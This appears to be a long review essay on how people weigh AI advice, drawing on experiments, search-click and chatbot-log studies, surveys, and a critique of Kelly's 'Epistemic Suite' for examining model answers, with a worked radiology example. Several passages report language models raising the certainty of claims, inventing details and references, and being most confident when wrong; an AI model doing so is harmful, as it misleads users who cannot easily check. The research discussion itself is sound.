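Marcoccia and colleagues find this degree of deference striking because people usually give advice too little weight. In a typical experiment, a person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then revises her own. Suppose she guesses that a dish has 100 calories, the adviser says 160 and she settles on 120. She has moved a third of the way, which is about average, although moving halfway would usually be more accurate.

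This comparison is less telling than it looks, because people with no opinion of their own do not discount advice in the same way. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew the food and made their own estimate before seeing five other people's. They kept their original number 52.5% of the time. The other group saw a letter such as "K" instead of the food's name, so they had only six other people's estimates to go on. These students weighed the estimates fairly evenly and were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the first group. A participant who has never seen *Like a Cat on a Highway* is in much the same position as the second group.

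Hard questions also increase reliance on advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports an experiment in which people with difficult tasks gave advice more weight than people with easy ones. They were less confident in their own estimates, but trusted the adviser no more. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found that people relied more on an algorithm, relative to a crowd of other people, as the task became harder. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that were hard for both people and the model, so they should have expected a lot of deference.

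Two of their results remain surprising. One is the loss of right answers, which cannot be explained by participants having had no idea. The other is how readily participants gave up their own view. They did not write down a first answer, but that alone should not have made them so ready to do so. In a second experiment, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did not ask for a first estimate either, yet knowing the name of the food was enough to make people favour some opinions over others and do worse.

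The confidence ratings are also surprising. The students who did not know the food were less confident than those who did (47% against 56%), so they seem to have recognised that they were missing something. In Study 2, film participants with AI and no stakes rated their confidence at 75.9 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. The tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly, but nothing suggests that the film participants were similarly cautious.

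*AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milan-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people interacted with seven "artificial advisers" of varying quality. The participants improved after receiving advice, but less than they could have, partly because they gave their own judgment too much weight.

### Why "I don't know" disappears

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. People may trust the AI, they may feel they have less to lose by committing to an answer when one is available, or a fluent answer may cut short the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. The experiments did not test these explanations against each other, but the confidence ratings in Study 2 help distinguish them.

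Without AI or stakes, people rated their confidence at 29.6 and were right 27.6% of the time, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy if we read the scale as a percentage. With AI, their confidence rose to 75.9, but they were right only 10% of the time. In *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026), Constantin sets this rise in confidence beside a fall in suspension from 44% to 3%, but that fall comes from Study 1b. In Study 2, which produced the confidence ratings, suspension fell from 17% to 1%. The starting rate may have been low because asking people for their confidence encouraged them to guess.

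Marcoccia and colleagues favour the idea that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. The ratings suggest a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and people's confidence rises above it. When there were stakes, confidence averaged 73.5 in the group with AI, and a person who thinks she has about a 74% chance of being right should answer when the break-even point is 50%. If the threshold had fallen, we would expect people to answer while still feeling unsure. The high ratings count against reduced effort as the main explanation, though someone who copies an answer to finish quickly may also rate her confidence carelessly.

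Trust has better support. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched an agent make choices and judged how confident it was. In one experiment, the agent behaved the same whether it was labelled a person or a computer algorithm, but participants rated the algorithm's confidence at 56.8 out of 100 and the person's at 48.0. The gap was only about 4 points on general-knowledge questions, which are closer to film trivia, and there was no clear gap for recognising emotions. This pattern fits the idea that people credit machines with confidence at tasks they expect machines to do well.

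In another of their experiments, people made a choice, received advice and could then change their minds. They did so more often when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. But across both sources, they reversed only 29.5% of the choices that the advice contradicted, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. People can also prefer an adviser without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither the AI's nor the human's advice changed how much they donated. A donation has no right answer, so people may have felt less need for help.

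Fluency is the hardest of the three to assess because none of the five experiments varied it. All 18 recorded answers are complete sentences that express no doubt, and several include invented details, such as a pentagram-shaped birthmark on Agatha's neck in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Researchers could show some people the full answer about the pirate ship and others only the word "wolf". If the single word had as much effect, fluency would explain little. They could also present the same answers as another participant's guesses to test how much the effect depends on the source being an AI.

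The timing of the answer may also matter. University of Waterloo's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know* describes an experiment in which about 100 people said whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France. With Internet access, they were about 5% more likely to say that they did not know. Whenever they said this, they had to look up the answer, so admitting ignorance was how they found out. In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before they had to admit that they did not know. Asking them whether they knew the answer before showing them the AI's advice would test whether this order matters.

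## How people treat model answers in ordinary use

In both sets of experiments, the researchers made sure that people would see wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own questions, usually get right answers and can check them however they like. Some evidence of whether they check comes from the web pages they visit, the messages they send to chatbots, and their own accounts of their habits.

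### Following the links

Google now places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, with links to some of its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined what people did after seeing one. The 900 American adults in the study had installed an app that recorded the pages they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced a summary.

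People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

Some of this difference could come from the searches themselves. Questions were especially likely to produce a summary, and a simple question may need no further reading. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the Pew data to allow for the wording of each search and each person's habits. They still found the differences, but do not claim that the summaries caused them.

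A randomised experiment supports that stronger claim. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For some of them, it removed the summaries without leaving a gap on the page. When a search triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. Agarwal and Sen later put the reduction at 39.8% in an article for ProMarket. People without the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

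The two studies disagree about how often people click at all, so the size of the effect is much less clear than its direction. Pew's researchers had to repeat each search in April to find out which links a person had probably seen, so they would have missed clicks on results that had since changed. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly, counted every click after a search, and studied only active users of desktop computers.

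A fall in clicks doesn't necessarily mean that people check less, because before the summaries existed they usually clicked a result to find an answer, not to confirm one they already had. Clicks on the summary's own sources measure checking better, but they leave out readers who compare the summary with the short extracts below it.

Not clicking can also be sensible. Suppose a summary is right 95% of the time, and opening a source takes one minute and always exposes a mistake. Checking is then worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer would be worse than losing 20 minutes, because 5% of 20 minutes is one minute. A mistake about a medicine's dose would be that serious, but one about an actor's age rarely would. If summaries were right 99% of the time, the threshold would rise to 100 minutes. The browsing records do not show what was at stake in each search, so nobody can tell from them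 whether 1% is too low.

The rate also depends on the setting. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an experiment with AI search for news, people opened an article cited in the AI's answer after 14.3% of searches. With ordinary results included, the figure was about 46%, compared with 53% for people using conventional search. The AI search users also searched again twice as often. However, people looking for news often want to read an article anyway, so these clicks may reflect interest more than doubt.

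ChatGPT users seem to follow links much less often than people who search with Google. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, and found a visit to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, against 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visit to an outside website from ChatGPT in those ten months. But ChatGPT did not search the web in many of these sessions, and someone who asks it to draft an email has no source to open.

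*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results increased people's trust in the results, even when the references were wrong or invented. If hardly anyone opens the links, a reference may reassure people mainly by suggesting that the answer could be checked, and an invented reference suggests the same thing.

### Questioning the chatbot

People can also examine an answer by asking the chatbot about it. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for this in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. The researchers searched each conversation for 11 behaviours that they consider signs of skilled use. Three of these involve judging what Claude produced: questioning its reasoning, checking its facts and pointing out missing context.

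The report's text describes these three behaviours mainly through differences and ratios, but two of the underlying rates can be worked out. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies to refine the work. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the rate of questioning Claude's reasoning 14.7 percentage points higher in these conversations than in the rest, and the main report says it was 5.6 times as high. If the rate in the rest was *x*, then

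5.6*x* − *x* = 14.7

so *x* is about 3%, and the rate with refinement is about 18%. Across all the conversations, users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16%. The same method gives about 20% for pointing out missing context.

Users did less of this in the 12.3% of conversations where Claude delivered something that looked finished, such as a document, an app or code. The percentages in this table are estimates from the same calculation, and the differences are Anthropic's own figures.

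| User's behaviour | No finished product | Finished product | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out missing context | 21% | 16% | −5.2 |
| Checks facts | – | – | −3.7 |
| Questions the reasoning | 16% | 13% | −3.1 |

The drop is between a fifth and a quarter for the two behaviours with estimated rates. It is more striking because people who asked for finished products were also more likely to explain their goal and refine the result, and refinement usually goes with more questioning.

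Anthropic suggests that a polished product may look as if it needs no further checking, which would fit the research on fluency. But it also notes that accuracy may matter less for some of these products, and that users may test them elsewhere. A person who asks for a program can run it, which reveals many faults better than asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The data do not distinguish among these explanations.

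The sample also leaves out anyone who asked one question, read the answer and left. These people did not question Claude in the conversation, so 16% is probably too high for chatbot use as a whole. On the other hand, the figure misses any user who silently compares an answer with what she already knows.

A larger study of conversation logs found more questioning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) collected 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. Some came from publicly shared conversations and the rest from ChatGPT users who had agreed to release theirs. A language model sorted the users' messages. Of the 368,644 that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

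This rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's figures, because Biswas and Lin counted individual replies and included users' corrections. They also had to leave out the last answer in each conversation, since nobody replied to it. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with one more checkable answer that the user simply accepted, the rate would fall from 28.7% to about 23%.

Users questioned answers far more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users checked or disputed the answer in over 70% of their replies. This group included 14.0% of the conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that bad technical advice is often easy to notice, for example when a program doesn't run.

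Answers usually gave little help to users who wanted to check them. Without a source, a user who asks "Are you sure?" gets more text from the same model. Biswas and Lin found a web address in only 1.33% of the answers, while their software detected an appeal to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9%. The software was right only about two-thirds of the time, and the released records may have lost some links, but the gap is still large.

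Neither study measured whether the chatbot's answers were right, so it is hard to say whether the questioning did any good. Suppose 90% of the answers in Biswas and Lin's data were right. Even if users had questioned every wrong answer, about two-thirds of their questions would have been about right ones. Questioning a right answer does little harm if the user then accepts it. But users who picked answers to question at random could also have produced the overall rate of 28.7%, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether people were telling good answers from bad ones.

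### What people say they do

Surveys can cover the checking that people do outside the chatbot. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week to describe tasks they had done with it. Most were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT. The participants gave 936 usable examples and said they had thought critically in 555 of them, or 59%.

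The more confident people were that the AI could do a task, the less often they reported critical thinking. Each additional point on a five-point confidence scale went with about half the odds of reporting it, while each additional point of confidence in their own ability went with about 30% higher odds. Their general trust in AI made no clear difference once Lee and colleagues allowed for confidence in the particular task. This is a correlation, like Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI followed more wrong advice, and people may have had good reasons for being confident.

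The participants' descriptions of how they checked are probably more useful than the 59%. In all, 114 mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources or their own expertise, but only 23 mentioned checking the sources the AI cited. One nurse had ChatGPT write a leaflet for patients newly diagnosed with diabetes, then compared it with her hospital's guidelines. A count of clicks on cited sources would miss that check, and a conversation log would show it only if she went back to ChatGPT with a correction.

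People who had not thought critically gave a range of reasons:

- 83 trusted or relied on the AI;
- 58 had difficulty judging its output, often because they did not know the subject;
- 55 considered the task trivial;
- 44 lacked time.

A sales worker with a daily quota said he used AI to save time and had little time left to consider the result. Another participant relied on colleagues to check marketing text, which is reasonable if they do check it. Skipping a check because the output is hard to judge is more worrying than skipping one because the task is trivial, since people who do not know a subject are also the most likely to need an answer.

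The 59% figure may be too high. Lee and colleagues defined critical thinking broadly enough to include setting a goal and improving a prompt, and a person can do both without judging the answer. They also showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking about it and let them choose which tasks to describe, so participants may have remembered their more careful work or wanted to appear careful.

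The wording of a question can change such results greatly. In a survey for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants chose factual content when asked which kinds of output they always verify. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American AI users how often they took various steps to verify answers. Only 14 said they always verified, 39 said they never did, and the other 947 were in between. The samples differed, and the first question also assumed that people always verify something.

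People who say they "sometimes" check AI answers could still produce the browsing records Pew found. Someone who clicks through to check one summary in 100 searches would match Pew's 1%. The most common way of checking in Warren and colleagues' survey was also to look for more information online, which need not involve the AI's own links.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they checked a model's answer when it mattered, as in a university essay, and others when it seemed strange or unclear. About 11% did not check at all. Checking strange answers is an easy way to catch obvious errors, but readers must know enough to find the answer strange.

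### Doubting answers that are right

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that is right, which is called under-reliance. This is harder to find in ordinary use because a researcher would need to know both that an answer was right and that the user did not act on it.

An experiment by Warren and colleagues comes fairly close to ordinary use. They showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right for some participants and wrong for others, and some answers came with sources or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. These additions slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever addition they saw. They presumably doubted some right answers as well, though they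 only rated what they saw and did not have to decide what to do about a real illness.

Extra caution about medical answers is sensible if it leads people to check them, but harmful if it leads them to ignore good advice. Warnings can have both effects. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but also more likely to reject correct answers.

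Some people avoid AI answers. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of participants to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like interface, for every search. Many dropped out, and others installed extensions to get around it. These participants may have disliked the interface or missed the ordinary results more than they distrusted the answers. Whatever their reasons, people who avoid an accurate tool miss its correct answers, as Shaw and Nave's participants did on the puzzles where they didn't open the chat.

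### When checking is likely to work

These records make it unlikely that people accept everything a chatbot tells them. They are also a reason not to apply the laboratory figures directly to daily life. When Shaw and Nave's participants asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it about four times in five, but they were solving low-stakes puzzles in a single session. Outside the laboratory, many people say they check more when the stakes are high, and they can consult guidelines, colleagues and search engines.

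In ordinary use, people also get some of the feedback that Shaw and Nave gave their paid group, especially in technical work. Without feedback, a person's trust can grow with every answer she accepts, right or wrong, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that she will check less as her confidence grows.

Selective checking can be a good policy. Under Lange's conditions for deferring to AI, users also need to examine an answer only when something gives them reason to. But many people check only when an answer seems wrong, and the film experiments showed how convincing a wrong answer can be to people who do not know the right one. Ordinary checking probably works best when the subject is familiar, the stakes are high and mistakes soon become obvious, and worst when a fluent mistake concerns something unfamiliar that does not seem to matter much.

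Researchers could test this by grading the answers in a collection like Biswas and Lin's and comparing how often users questioned the right and wrong ones. If the two rates were nearly equal, whether users questioned an answer would have little to do with whether it was true, even if they questioned many answers.

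## The Epistemic Suite, a procedure for examining an answer before judging it

People who check only the answers that look wrong will miss convincing mistakes. *The Epistemic Suite* (Kelly, 2025) proposes a procedure for examining convincing answers before judging them. Matthew Kelly, of Library Management Australia, wants to keep human deliberation "in charge of what counts as knowledge". The paper extends his earlier theoretical work in *Situated Epistemic Infrastructures* (2025), which argues that language models expose how fragile existing systems of knowledge are.

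The Suite is a set of instructions that a user pastes into a chatbot. The user then gives the chatbot a passage that a language model wrote and asks where the passage may sound better supported than it is. The chatbot should not say whether the passage is true, because that decision belongs to the user.

### Performances and reasons

Kelly thinks occasional factual errors are fairly manageable. He worries more that people routinely accept fluent text as if it came with reasons. They judge an answer by its confident tone, tidy structure and citations, which he calls judging a performance. This is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues call epistemia.

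He names four patterns to look for. Confidence laundering is presenting uncertain claims as certain. Narrative compression is smoothing over contradictions to make a better story. Displaced authority is hiding or misattributing the source of a claim. Temporal drift is ignoring changes in what a term means.

There is now good evidence for the first pattern. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports, and measured whether each new version kept the original's certainty. When the models paraphrased X-ray findings, 24% to 38% of the new versions differed in certainty. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse. One Claude model raised the certainty of 20% of the medical examples after one paraphrase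 and 40% after five. Several of the models were small, so the best current models may do better.

Kelly doubts that the usual remedies are enough. Requiring every answer to cite sources, for example, might only make a poor answer look more official. His doubt is supported by the experiment in which even invented references increased people's trust in AI search.

Kelly goes too far when he suggests that words such as "error" and "bias" lose their basis once a model supplies the frame of reference. In *Like a Cat on a Highway*, Monica drives a blue Toyota regardless of what a chatbot answers. Kelly also classifies invented references as a type of error in one of his own lenses, and a reference can only be invented if there is a fact about whether the source exists.

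Kelly's first rule is to ask how an answer was produced before asking whether it is true. That means looking at the prompt, the training data, the model's design and any later training. This order makes sense when the claim is hard to check, since learning that a chatbot answered from memory gives the reader a reason for caution. When the claim is easy to check, it is usually quicker to check it directly. Users can see their own prompt and perhaps whether the chatbot searched the web, but they know very little about its design or training. If they ask the chatbot about these, its answer needs the same examination.

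### Examining from outside or redesigning the model

Kelly contrasts the Suite with proposals to build better models. *Beyond Prediction* (Wright, 2025) describes a system that would keep an explicit list of its beliefs and accept a new one only when its justification passed a threshold, such as 95% probability. It would store the reasons for each belief, drop or revise beliefs that contradicted each other, and record every change in a log that nobody could secretly alter.

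An obvious gap in this blueprint is that a system can contain a false belief without being inconsistent. An unalterable log would then preserve the mistake, though it would at least show a user where the mistake came from.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) instead proposes a central component that would estimate how probable a statement is, with training meant to keep those estimates honest. A separate layer would then release the answer, withhold it, or check it against a safety rule first.

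Kelly also contrasts the Suite with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he thinks aims to reduce human supervision, while the Suite gives people more to interpret. He does not reject redesign, and expects it could prevent many errors at the source.

A better model would probably help most users more than the Suite, because it would help even when they did nothing. But it would not lead them to examine its claims, which takes some work outside the model.

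### The twenty lenses

A "lens" in the Suite is a short set of instructions for finding one kind of problem. It describes what to look for, gives a typical finding, and usually lists cases the model should not flag. Kelly sorts the lenses into four groups.

| Group | Lenses | Typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Confidence Laundering Detector, Recursive Reflexivity Engine, Cognitive Dissonance Tracking System, Ground Truth Dissolver | Unsupported certainty, or a phrase such as "experts universally agree" |
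| Cultural and affective | Power Signature Mapper, Meta-Legitimacy Engine, Intercultural Legitimacy Engine, Embodied Sense Engine, Narrative Coherence Calibrator, Symbolic Anchor Engine | Sources from only a few institutions, or an explanation that is too neat |
| Error and drift | Simulated Epistemic Error Taxonomy, Temporal Epistemic Drift Detector, Contradiction Mapping Engine, Relational Repair Module, Epistemic Triage Protocol | Invented references, or an apology followed by the same mistake |
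| Meta-governance | Friendship Simulation Engine, Liberal Tolerance Engine, Consent-Bound Critique Engine, Historical Contextualization Engine, Scientism Detection Engine | Criticism that the user did not ask for, or missing points of view |

Many of these lenses concern fairness, power or the tone of a conversation more than whether a claim is well supported. They could be useful for a policy report but would add little for someone who wants to know what "PGGB" stands for. Kelly does not expect anyone to use all twenty every time.

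The Confidence Laundering Detector deals with claims that sound more certain than the evidence allows. The model checks for unqualified assertions and for missing or irrelevant sources. Kelly also suggests a counterfactual test, where the user removes or changes an important piece of evidence and asks again. If the answer is just as confident, the confidence probably did not come from that evidence. This test closely resembles the rough test of examination described earlier, but it applies to the model instead of the reader.

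The Recursive Reflexivity Engine is a lens that applies to the Suite's own findings. If three lenses flag the same phrase, a user may think she has found three problems. Under this lens, the model should point out the repetition and treat the three flags as one problem. The Engine can also pause or veto the other lenses when they keep producing the same criticism without new evidence.

This precaution is sound because the lenses usually all run on one model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement among one model's outputs is not necessarily further evidence.

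The Epistemic Triage Protocol governs how much examination to do. At the start, it can recommend beginning, pausing or deferring the examination. Kelly's instructions suggest one or two foundational lenses for routine text, three or four for disputed material, and many only when the stakes are high. Later, the protocol sets the order of the findings and helps determine when to stop.

### Outputs and stopping

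The lenses produce four kinds of output. A flag marks a possible problem, and an annotation explains it or adds context. A contradiction map lays out a conflict, for example between a demand for transparency and a promise of privacy. A suspension log records that the procedure stopped, why, and what would have to change before it could continue.

The template for each finding requires the model to quote the relevant phrase, connect it to the purpose of the lens in one sentence, and rate the signal as absent, weak, moderate or strong. If the model finds nothing, it should report that.

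The examination should stop after two consecutive triage cycles that do not materially change how the user interprets the answer. It can also stop if it is straining the conversation. Kelly borrows a warning from research on audits that more procedure can look like rigour while crowding out judgment.

The instructions are inconsistent about this rule. One sample prompt runs three lenses in a row and stops if two consecutive *lenses* yield only weak signals or none, so the third might never run, even if it was the only one suited to the problem. Kelly also describes suspension as something the user declares, while the training steps include automatic suspension after two cycles.

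When the Suite suspends, either the examination stops or the model stops generating text, whatever the user believes. This differs from a person's suspension of judgment, and each can happen without the other. The procedure may stop because two cycles found nothing new in an answer that the user already has good reason to accept, and she believes it. She may also remain undecided while the lenses are still running. A suspension log is not evidence that the answer is correct, since the answer may have problems that the model could not detect.

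Kelly distinguishes suspension from a chatbot's ordinary refusal, which users can often get around by rewording the request. A suspension should last until someone resolves the recorded problem, such as a missing source. But nothing in the Suite enforces this, because the Suite is text in a conversation and a user can start a new conversation.

### Why Kelly resists putting triage into logic

Kelly considers whether formal logic could capture the triage protocol. Logicians who study knowledge often use the axiom

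K*p* → *p*

which means that if someone knows *p*, then *p* is true. A similar rule for triage might be

*F* → *A*

where *F* means that a lens has raised a flag and *A* means that the relevant lenses should run. Kelly objects that a flag is not enough, because running more lenses must also be appropriate for the people involved. He adds a condition *C* for this, which he calls care:

(*F* ∧ *C*) → *A*

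But he argues that no formula can determine when *C* holds, because that depends on the relationship, the context and a person's judgment. The protocol may also recommend suspending itself, *S*, so the rule becomes *F* → (*A* ∨ *S*), which does not specify whether to choose *A* or *S*.

The argument shows less than Kelly suggests, because a formal rule can include a condition without specifying how to tell whether it is met. "If the operation is needed and the patient consents, operate" is a formal rule, even though a doctor must still find out whether the patient consents. Kelly could write down his rule and leave *C* for a person to decide. The two-cycle limit already works this way, because someone has to judge what counts as a material change.

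His more modest conclusion, that no formula can replace judgment about whether further examination is worthwhile, is reasonable. He presents the comparison with logic as an illustration, not a proof.

### One medical answer, step by step

In Kelly's example, a chatbot tells a user that "the patient will experience" some outcome when the evidence supports only a probability. The Suite would flag "will" and suggest using "may", adding an explicit qualification, or giving a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in similar patients.

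Belem and colleagues describe a radiology report that noted extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. A small model, Qwen3 8B, paraphrased the report and stated that COPD was the cause. Suppose the patient asks a chatbot to explain the report in simple terms, and it answers, "The extra space behind your breastbone comes from COPD, and you will become more breathless."

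She begins with triage. The answer makes a medical claim that could affect her treatment, so Kelly's guidance would support examining it thoroughly. She has consented by asking for criticism of the answer. She then considers how the chatbot produced the answer. It had the text of the report but not the X-ray, her medical history or any other test results, and she had asked it to keep things simple.

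Next she runs several lenses, which might produce these findings:

| Lens | Finding | Evidence | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence Laundering Detector | Treats a possible cause as established | "comes from COPD", where the report said "possibly" | Strong |
| Confidence Laundering Detector | Predicts an outcome with certainty | "will become more breathless", which is not in the report | Strong |
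| Narrative Coherence Calibrator | Leaves out the other explanations | The report mentioned several | Moderate |
| Simulated Epistemic Error Taxonomy | Misplaced certainty | "comes from" and "will" | Strong |

The Recursive Reflexivity Engine should show that the last row repeats the first two. A contradiction map could record the conflict between her request for a simple answer and her need to hear the other explanations.

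She can also try the counterfactual test by telling the chatbot to suppose that a breathing test found no sign of COPD. If it still answers "comes from COPD", its certainty does not depend on evidence that should affect it.

If two more cycles don't change her view of the answer, the procedure stops, and the log lists a doctor's opinion or a breathing test as reasons to resume. She now has to make up her own mind. She will probably suspend judgment about whether she has COPD, but she could reasonably accept that she does if a doctor had diagnosed her years ago.

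Changing "comes from" to "may come from" would make the answer more accurate but tell her little, because "may" is true whether 5 or 95 in 100 patients with this finding have COPD. The base rate would be far more useful. She would need to get it from her doctor or a medical source, since the chatbot could make up a number as easily as a diagnosis.

A model's use of "may" can also be a matter of style. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compared models' wording with the probabilities they assign to their answers. When GPT-3.5-Turbo, now a very old model, wrote "may be" in answers to medical questions, the average probability it assigned to those answers was 0.999. Persuading a chatbot to hedge may therefore change only its wording.

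Most of the benefit in this example came from comparing the answer with the report, which the patient could have done herself in a minute. A model might still help, because people find these comparisons difficult. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts expressed more certainty, the participants agreed only weakly (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with the consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person.

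That result supports the Confidence Laundering Detector when there is an original text to compare with, but gives much less support when there is none. Older automated methods, which scored each text separately, often missed differences in certainty that the researchers had deliberately introduced.

### When a model examines its own answer

The patient had a report to compare with the answer, but the reader who asked about "PGGB" had only the answer. "PGGB stands for Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" has the same form as a correct expansion of NASA. Under the instructions, the model should not flag reasonable certainty about well-established matters. To follow them, it must identify which matters are well established, but it may not detect that it has just invented an expansion.

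In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four open families reported moderate confidence in their correct answers and high confidence in their fabricated ones. They scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores below 0.5 mean that the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

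In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 39% of a set of Indian riddles correctly and then judged its own answers. It approved every right answer but rejected only 4% of the wrong ones. Someone who kept only the approved answers would have been right about 40% of the time, barely better than the original 39%. Google has since released much stronger models, but the problem persists in newer models. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that a model's stated confidence is still too unreliable for the model to decide by itself which lines of reasoning to abandon.

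*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on recognising a teenager's writing and asked them to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, often about its own reasoning. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when judging the texts without being told who wrote them. A model can evidently describe its own bias convincingly without becoming less biased.

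The Suite calls for this kind of writing, so its technical names and strength ratings could make the examination look more rigorous than it is. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a similar danger in software. In its example, a model generates pneumonia as a hypothesis, and the program stores it as an observation because it came from an "expert tool". The diagnosis is then treated as better established although nobody has learned anything new about the patient, and rereading an answer through twenty lenses would not add any information about her either.

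Kelly anticipates much of this. He says that when a model reports having "run" a lens, users should examine the report and interpret its findings themselves, not take it as evidence that the model ran the lens. In his training steps, he also asks users to check whether each finding cites specific words or merely repeats the Suite's vocabulary.

This reply works well for some findings. If a flag quotes "will" and the report says "possibly", the patient can confirm it without trusting the model. It works less well for problems the model misses, because she has nothing to interpret when it reports no findings. She may then become more confident in the answer.

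Kelly's instructions do not prevent a user from giving the answer to a different model, but this would help only with mistakes that the two models do not share.

### The burden on the user

Kelly says that no current model practises the Suite by itself, so users must paste the whole of Appendix B into a conversation before first using the Suite. The appendix is several thousand words long and contains instructions for every lens, a seven-step training programme, four tests of whether the model has understood, and rules for keeping records. If the chatbot has no memory, users must repeat this in each new conversation.

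A full examination also takes time. If the patient spent 15 seconds reading each of twenty reports, one cycle would take five minutes, and she would not yet have checked anything outside the conversation. People rarely open even the links in Google's AI summaries, so few are likely to complete a full examination.

More lenses also produce more false alarms. Suppose each lens independently flags 5% of good answers by mistake. With two lenses, about 10% of good answers would receive at least one false flag. With twenty, 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, would. The real figure would probably be lower, because one model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. But a user who saw flags on most good answers would soon learn to ignore the flags.

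Kelly considers overuse of the Suite a failure, and warns that constant criticism could destroy the conversation it is meant to protect. He wants users to examine an answer more closely when more is at stake, and accepts a decision not to use the Suite as a legitimate result.

This is sensible, but it leaves open when someone would start using the Suite. Kelly says users should invoke it when they notice signs of trouble, such as misplaced certainty in fluent text, but by then they have already done the hardest part. He also suggests using it for legal briefs, medical suggestions and similar material, which is better advice because people can usually recognise high stakes without first spotting a mistake.

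The Suite may therefore suit a hospital or newsroom better than a person asking a quick question. An organization could write a short version, train its staff and decide in advance which documents to use it on. Kelly worries that organizations would reduce the Suite to a "hallucination check" button and use it to deflect criticism. To guard against this, he proposes visible records and a way for the people affected to challenge the findings.

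### What a trial would have to show

Kelly writes that using the Suite manually has alerted users to confidence laundering and similar problems, but he reports no controlled trial. He would judge the Suite more by whether it slows premature conclusions and makes hidden problems visible than by accuracy.

A trial should test whether the Suite makes people respond more to how well a claim is supported. Slowing people down is not enough, because someone who accepts a false answer after ten minutes is no better off than someone who accepts it after ten seconds.

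Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model told to justify the answer.

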